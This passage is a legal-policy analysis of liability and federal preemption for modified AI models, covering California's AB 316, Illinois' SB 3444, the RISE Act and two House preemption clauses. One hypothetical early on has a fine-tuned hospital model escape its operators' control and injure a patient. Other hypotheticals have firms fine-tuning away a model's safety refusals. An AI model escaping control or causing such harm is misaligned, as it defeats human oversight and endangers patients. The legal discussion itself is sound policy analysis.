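California has already passed a narrower law, AB 316, by Assemblymember Maggy Krell. Under it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026). Newsom approved the bill in October 2025. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) describes it as a response to cases in which AI had encouraged children to harm themselves.

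An earlier draft, reproduced by LegiPlex, covered only defendants who had "developed or used" AI. The firm changed a model and posted it but did not use it to hurt anyone, so under that wording it could have argued that it had neither developed nor used the model. Adding "modified" closed this possible gap, though fine-tuning might have counted as development anyway.

AB 316 matters most when a model acts with little human direction. In an earlier example, a hospital group fine-tuned a model to run equipment, and the model escaped the group's control and injured a patient. The group cannot defend itself by saying the model made the decision. It can still show that it could not have foreseen the accident, or that the original developer had hidden a fault.

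The law does not create a new right to sue or make the original developer responsible for a modifier's choices. Defendants can present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, so the AI company could still blame the firm and the criminal. A commentary on Mondaq reasonably calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

### Bills that would protect developers

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, introduced by Senator Bill Cunningham on February 4, 2026, would have made it harder for victims to sue. Under *SB3444* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), a developer would not be liable for critical harms from its frontier model if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also meet the publication requirements by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules or making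 a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

OpenAI supported the bill (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Experts told Fortune (2026) that it was unlikely to pass because it was so weak on corporate liability. On May 22, the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's record. A rival bill, SB 3261, would have made developers liable when their models caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death.

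Under SB 3444, a company that published its safety documents but carelessly released a dangerous model could have owed nothing after someone fine-tuned it and caused a disaster. The victims would have had to seek damages from whoever modified the model. Because the protection covered only critical harms, a person injured in a small attack could have sued the company for ordinary carelessness, but the victims of a much larger attack could not have.

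The exception for recklessness would also have discouraged testing. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known serious risk. A company that tested a fine-tuned version, found it dangerous and published the weights anyway would risk losing its protection, while a company that had not run the test could claim it was merely careless, as long as its published protocol did not promise the test.

Some modifiers might have qualified for the protection too. SB 3444 defined a developer as anyone who had "trained" at least one frontier model, without SB 53's separate condition on how much computing power that person had used. A company that fine-tuned someone else's frontier model could have argued that it had trained one. The liability shield would have given modifiers a reason to claim that they inherit the original model's compute, which they have good reason to deny under the transparency acts.

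Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would offer more limited protection. It mainly concerns professionals, such as doctors, who use AI in their work, and it would protect developers from some claims if they published documentation about their products. The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act* text defines this documentation to include the hidden instructions a model receives, the principles used to train or fine-tune it, and the guidance given to people who rate its answers. If a clinic fine-tuned its own copy, the developer's documents would no longer fully describe the model the doctor was using. Protection based on accurate disclosure is therefore harder to justify for harm caused by the clinic's changes.

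### Where the cost should fall

There is a good economic argument for making the original developer pay. The developer decides whether to publish the weights and which safeguards to build, and it can usually buy insurance. Having to pay for the harm its releases make possible gives it a reason to weigh that harm before it acts. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks from AI, would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm, which it defines to include 100 deaths within 12 months from models that a frontier developer "developed or controlled". The "or" matters for open-weight models because a company that gives up control of a model has still developed it.

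Open-source developers can object that a company earns nothing from most downloaded copies, so it cannot cover the cost of accidents by charging users a little more. The company might stop publishing weights, which would hurt the researchers and hospitals that use them safely. Withholding the weights may be right for a model that could help kill thousands of people. But under a strict rule, a developer that could not get affordable insurance could also withhold the weights of a much less dangerous model.

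Making only the modifier liable seems fairer when the modifier created the danger. The modifier chose the training data, knows what the new version is for and can test it before anyone uses it. But victims often cannot find the worst modifiers or collect from them, so this rule would leave many victims without compensation. It would also give the original developer little financial reason to build safeguards that survive cheap fine-tuning.

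Courts can instead divide responsibility according to fault. This suits modified models because the facts vary so much from case to case. A hospital group that accidentally weakens a model's safeguards after the developer promised they were durable deserves less blame than a firm that advertises a version with no safeguards. The disadvantage is that a company cannot know before publishing a model whether a jury will assign it 5 percent of the fault or 50 percent, and victims may have to pay for expensive experts to help establish each party's share.

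The rule for defendants who cannot be found or cannot pay can matter as much as the percentages of fault. Suppose the injured patient has lost $2 million in medical costs and earnings, and a jury awards another $3 million for pain and suffering. The jury assigns 60 percent of the fault to the criminal, 25 percent to the firm and 15 percent to the company, but the criminal has disappeared and the firm is bankrupt.

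In a California negligence case, each defendant is responsible for all of the economic loss but only its own share of the rest. The company would pay the full $2 million in economic loss plus 15 percent of the other $3 million, for a total of $2.45 million.

The AI LEAD Act's rule is confusing because it makes defendants "jointly and severally liable", which normally means that any one of them can be made to pay the whole amount, but only for "the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Read literally, this would limit the company's share to 15 percent of $5 million, or $750,000. Congress could raise that amount by making the original developer cover a bankrupt modifier's share, just as the bill already makes a deployer cover an absent developer's. That would help the patient, but the company would pay more because a stranger had gone bankrupt.

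## What federal preemption would leave to the states

Under the US Constitution, Congress can preempt, or override, state rules on modified models, either by passing a valid law that conflicts with them or by expressly forbidding states to regulate the subject. In 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put forward two texts with very different preemption clauses. Under the Great American AI Act, a state that wanted to revive SB 1047's rule would probably have to wait three years. Under the FRONTIER Act, the state could probably revive the duty of care but not the public documents that went with it.

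### The two clauses

The U.S. House of Representatives' June draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would stop states from keeping or passing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The clause covers models of every size. "Development" means what a developer does before deploying a model, including training, fine-tuning, and deciding whether the model meets safety thresholds for deployment.

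States could still apply general laws and common-law remedies, which are those developed by courts and include most of tort law. They could also regulate activities "upon or after the deployment" of a model, such as distributing it or selling products based on it. The preemption clause and the draft's requirement for independent verification would both expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them.

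The FRONTIER Act followed in July. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the earlier draft. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure of catastrophic risks and how developers manage them;
- audits and other assessments of that work by outsiders;
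- reports to government about safety and security incidents.

Section 9 does not affect rules protecting minors, rules on what AI state governments buy and use, or general laws that do not target AI developers. States could also regulate companies that deploy AI systems and people who use them, subject to a condition discussed below. The section has no expiry date.

According to Rep. Lori Trahan's summary, the clause is meant to preempt laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. The word "new" makes it less certain that it would. If "new" means "adopted after the federal act", all three laws would survive. It more likely means "beyond what the federal act requires", in which case a state could keep enforcing duties that match the federal ones. The drafters could remove the doubt by naming the state laws or deleting the word.

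### Reviving the duty of care

Suppose that in 2027 California enacts SB 1047's duty of reasonable care for frontier models, including the duties to test fine-tuned versions and withhold the weights if the risk is unreasonable.

The June draft would almost certainly block the testing duty, because the draft's definition of development includes evaluating a model before deployment. California might try to save the rest with a distribution rule that bars anyone from publishing weights that pose an unreasonable risk. That rule would seem to be allowed, because publication happens "upon" deployment.

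Courts may look past that wording. In *Congress Should Do Something*, an analysis published by the Institute for Law and AI, Bullock (2026) expects judges to ask what a state law does in practice. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which the Supreme Court rejected a California ban on certain meat sales because it effectively regulated how slaughterhouses operated, and federal law barred states from adding such requirements. By the same reasoning, he thinks the June draft would displace a state law if developers could realistically comply only by changing how they develop models.

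A rule on publishing weights has a fair chance of passing this test. A company could comply without retraining the model, by keeping it on its own servers. But the company would first have to judge whether the risk was unreasonable, and the draft treats a very similar judgment as part of development. A court could reasonably decide either way.

If Section 9 bars only obligations in the three listed areas (disclosure, outside assessment and reporting to government), California could not require a published safety protocol, an outside audit or incident reports. The state's duty of care would survive, because a developer's own tests and decisions to withhold weights fall outside those areas.

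Enforcement would be harder than under SB 1047 because California could not routinely require developers to show that they had tested fine-tuned versions. The Attorney General could still demand testing records in an investigation or lawsuit, using general powers that do not target AI developers, but would first need some reason to suspect a problem.

An AI company could argue for a much broader ban by pointing to the condition on state rules for deployers and users. States may make such rules only if they impose no substantive obligations on developers "with respect to model development, training, evaluation, or release". The company would say that this condition makes little sense if states can impose those obligations anyway. Under this reading, California could not bring back the duty of care at all. Because section 9 never expires, it would then be worse for the state than the June draft.

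The three-areas reading is stronger because the condition appears in a list of what section 9 leaves alone. A state law that doesn't qualify for that exception is still valid unless the prohibition itself covers it. The condition also has a narrower use, which is to stop a state from presenting a disclosure duty on developers as a rule for deployers. In June the sponsors had written a ban on regulating development, and in July they left it out. Trahan's summary also describes the preemption as matching "the governance functions the Act occupies".

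States would still face a risk in court. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Supreme Court said that it does not presume in favor of state law when Congress has written an express preemption clause. A company could also argue that a state ban on risky releases would frustrate Congress's decision to leave most releases to developers. The Court accepted a similar argument in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), where it held that a federal safety standard that deliberately gave carmakers a choice of restraints preempted a lawsuit over a missing airbag.

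That comparison is weaker here because nothing in the FRONTIER Act clearly gives developers a right to release a risky model. The Act allows only an emergency order to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk, but that rule binds federal officials, not states. If Congress had wanted to bar states from restricting releases too, it could have extended the rule to them.

### Modifiers whom nobody could regulate

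Section 9 defines an "artificial intelligence developer" as an entity that "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" a model for its own use or someone else's. The definition has no compute threshold. A hospital group that fine-tunes a model has trained it in the ordinary sense, and a firm that merges two models has probably produced a new one. But the act's duties apply only to frontier developers, and most modifiers are not frontier developers if they count only their own compute.

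A state could not, for example, require anyone who posts a fine-tuned frontier model to report whether the model still refuses questions about weapons. Section 9 would bar this as a disclosure requirement about catastrophic risk, even though federal law would not require the modifier to publish anything.

The definition excludes an entity that is "solely a deployer", so the state could require a risk disclosure from a company that hosts an unmodified model. If the company first fine-tuned the model to remove its refusals, it would no longer be solely a deployer, and section 9 would protect it from the disclosure duty.

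It is reasonable to argue that small modifiers need protection. A university group that improves a model's Portuguese, for example, should not have to study the disclosure laws of 50 states before posting the result. Section 9 protects such groups, but it also protects a firm that advertises a model with no safeguards. Congress could instead protect small modifiers with a federal exemption limited to harmless changes.

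The gap may be smaller for models below 10^26 operations. The act defines "catastrophic risk" as a risk from a frontier developer's frontier model, and the provisions on disclosure and auditing both use that term. A state could argue that these provisions do not apply to models such as Kimi K2.5. The provision on incident reporting is broader, covering "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". Read literally, it would stop a state from requiring a report even if a modified version of Kimi K2.5 helped cause a disaster, and federal law would not require one either. A state could cite the provision's heading, which refers to "frontier AI", but courts rarely let a heading override the text.

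The June draft, by contrast, closely follows Dean Ball's definition, under which a fine-tuner is the developer of the fine-tuned model. A state rule about how to fine-tune would therefore regulate development. The state could argue that the draft allows the rule because fine-tuning a published model happens after the original's deployment. But Ball's wording suggests that each version has its own development and deployment. Under that reading, states could regulate how a modifier distributes the finished version but not how it makes it.

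The choice of preemption clause could determine whether California's AB 2013 stays in force. The law requires developers of generative AI systems, including people who substantially modify them, to publish information about their training data. Bullock thinks the June draft would almost certainly preempt it. Section 9 probably would not, because the law is not about catastrophic risk.

### Licence revocation and tort law

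Both texts would probably allow SB 1000's procedure for licensees who remove image labels. The June draft allows states to regulate conduct after deployment, and image labels fall outside section 9's three areas. But under the development-ban reading, companies could challenge the procedure as an obligation about release. They could also challenge the underlying duty to build labels into AI systems.

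A version for frontier models would be more vulnerable to preemption. Suppose a state required a developer to end a customer's licence, and tell the Attorney General, after learning that the customer had removed safeguards against weapons work. On the three-areas reading, the state could still require the developer to end the licence, but not to tell the Attorney General, because the developer would be reporting a "material failure of a safety mitigation", one of the incidents that section 9 lists.

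Ordinary tort law would survive under either text, though the June draft protects it more clearly because it expressly preserves common-law remedies. Section 9 relies on its exception for general laws, and its prohibition covers any "other requirement" as well as laws and regulations. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court treated common-law duties as "requirements" under a federal law on medical devices.

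If a hospital group sued a developer for not warning that fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals, the developer might cite that case to argue that the lawsuit imposed a new duty to disclose catastrophic risk. The exception should defeat this argument, because the duty to warn applies to makers of many products and does not target AI developers. Congress could avoid the dispute by restoring the June sentence on common-law remedies.

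The table summarizes the likely results.

| State rule | June draft | Section 9, three-areas reading | Section 9, development-ban reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care covering modified models | Mostly barred for three years | Allowed, without required disclosure, outside audits or incident reports | Barred |
| Risk reports from people who fine-tune frontier models | Probably barred for three years | Barred | Barred |
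| Ending a licence when the licensee removes image labels | Allowed | Allowed | Uncertain |
| Negligence and product liability | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

### How the clause became narrower

Section 9 followed several broader attempts to override state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with laws the administration considered "onerous".

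On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress legislative recommendations seeking a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called them "light on protection", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law. The recommendations could not displace any state law by themselves, and a policy statement would not bind the courts, so a statute would matter much more.

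The administration also worked against state frontier bills. In February, it told a Utah Senate leader that Republican Representative Doug Fiefia's HB 286 was "unfixable". The bill used the same 10^26 threshold as SB 53 and required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

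Fiefia was among 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against the June draft's preemption clause. They predicted that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". Their fear is reasonable because the meaning of "specifically regulating" is uncertain, and a state might drop a valid law to avoid years of litigation. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) objected that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

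Bullock viewed the federal proposal more favorably. He called the draft's safety rules the best yet proposed, mainly because the Commerce Department could write detailed regulations and supervise auditors in ways that state agencies could not. He still thought the draft as written would do more harm than good, because it would also block stronger state laws that might otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029. He would have accepted replacing state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting with federal rules on the same subjects.

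Section 9 comes close to that exchange, except that it defines "developer" broadly. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) preferred the FRONTIER Act as a whole to the June draft but still wanted changes.

Obernolte wants preemption to give companies one set of rules. According to the sponsors' summary, as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), uniform standards would prevent a patchwork of state regulation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

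That estimate is of little use for assessing section 9, because it depends on CCIA's own assumptions and concerns state AI laws in general. Section 9 covers three subjects and leaves most rules on using AI in place. Complying with several frontier acts probably costs much less, since California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions. The patchwork argument would be stronger if states adopted different fine-tuning thresholds, because someone who modifies a model could then be responsible for it in one state but not in another.

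### From a uniform rule to a federal floor

Trahan's November outline of a revised FRONTIER Act proposes "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. If the FRONTIER Act has not passed by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lau and colleagues put the new Democratic majorities at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, too few to override a veto without Republican votes. A federal law setting minimum standards that states could exceed would therefore probably need the approval of a president whose administration has spent a year trying to override state AI laws.

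*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December 1 panel whose speakers did not entirely disagree. Fiefia, who plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah, was willing to leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but wanted states to keep control of subjects such as child safety and fraud. He also criticized the June draft's three-year ban on state action, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, said the industry wanted consistent rules and that preemption was not an end in itself. Alan Butler, who leads EPIC, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts.

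A federal floor would let states revive much more of SB 1047. California could restore the duty of care along with a published protocol, and New York could restore its ban on unreasonably risky releases. Either state could also require modifiers to publish risk reports, since the federal act would require nothing from most of them. But the federal 72-hour limit for reporting incidents would presumably replace SB 53's 15-day deadline.

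Courts would have a harder time with a state law that protected the public better than federal law in one respect and worse in another. Suppose a state required modifiers to report incidents within 15 days but excused original developers from reporting incidents involving versions modified by others. The state law would add a report that federal law does not require from most modifiers, but remove one that federal law might require from the original developer. If a court compared each provision separately, it could keep the modifier's duty and strike down the exemption. If it compared the laws as a whole, it would have to decide which report was worth more.
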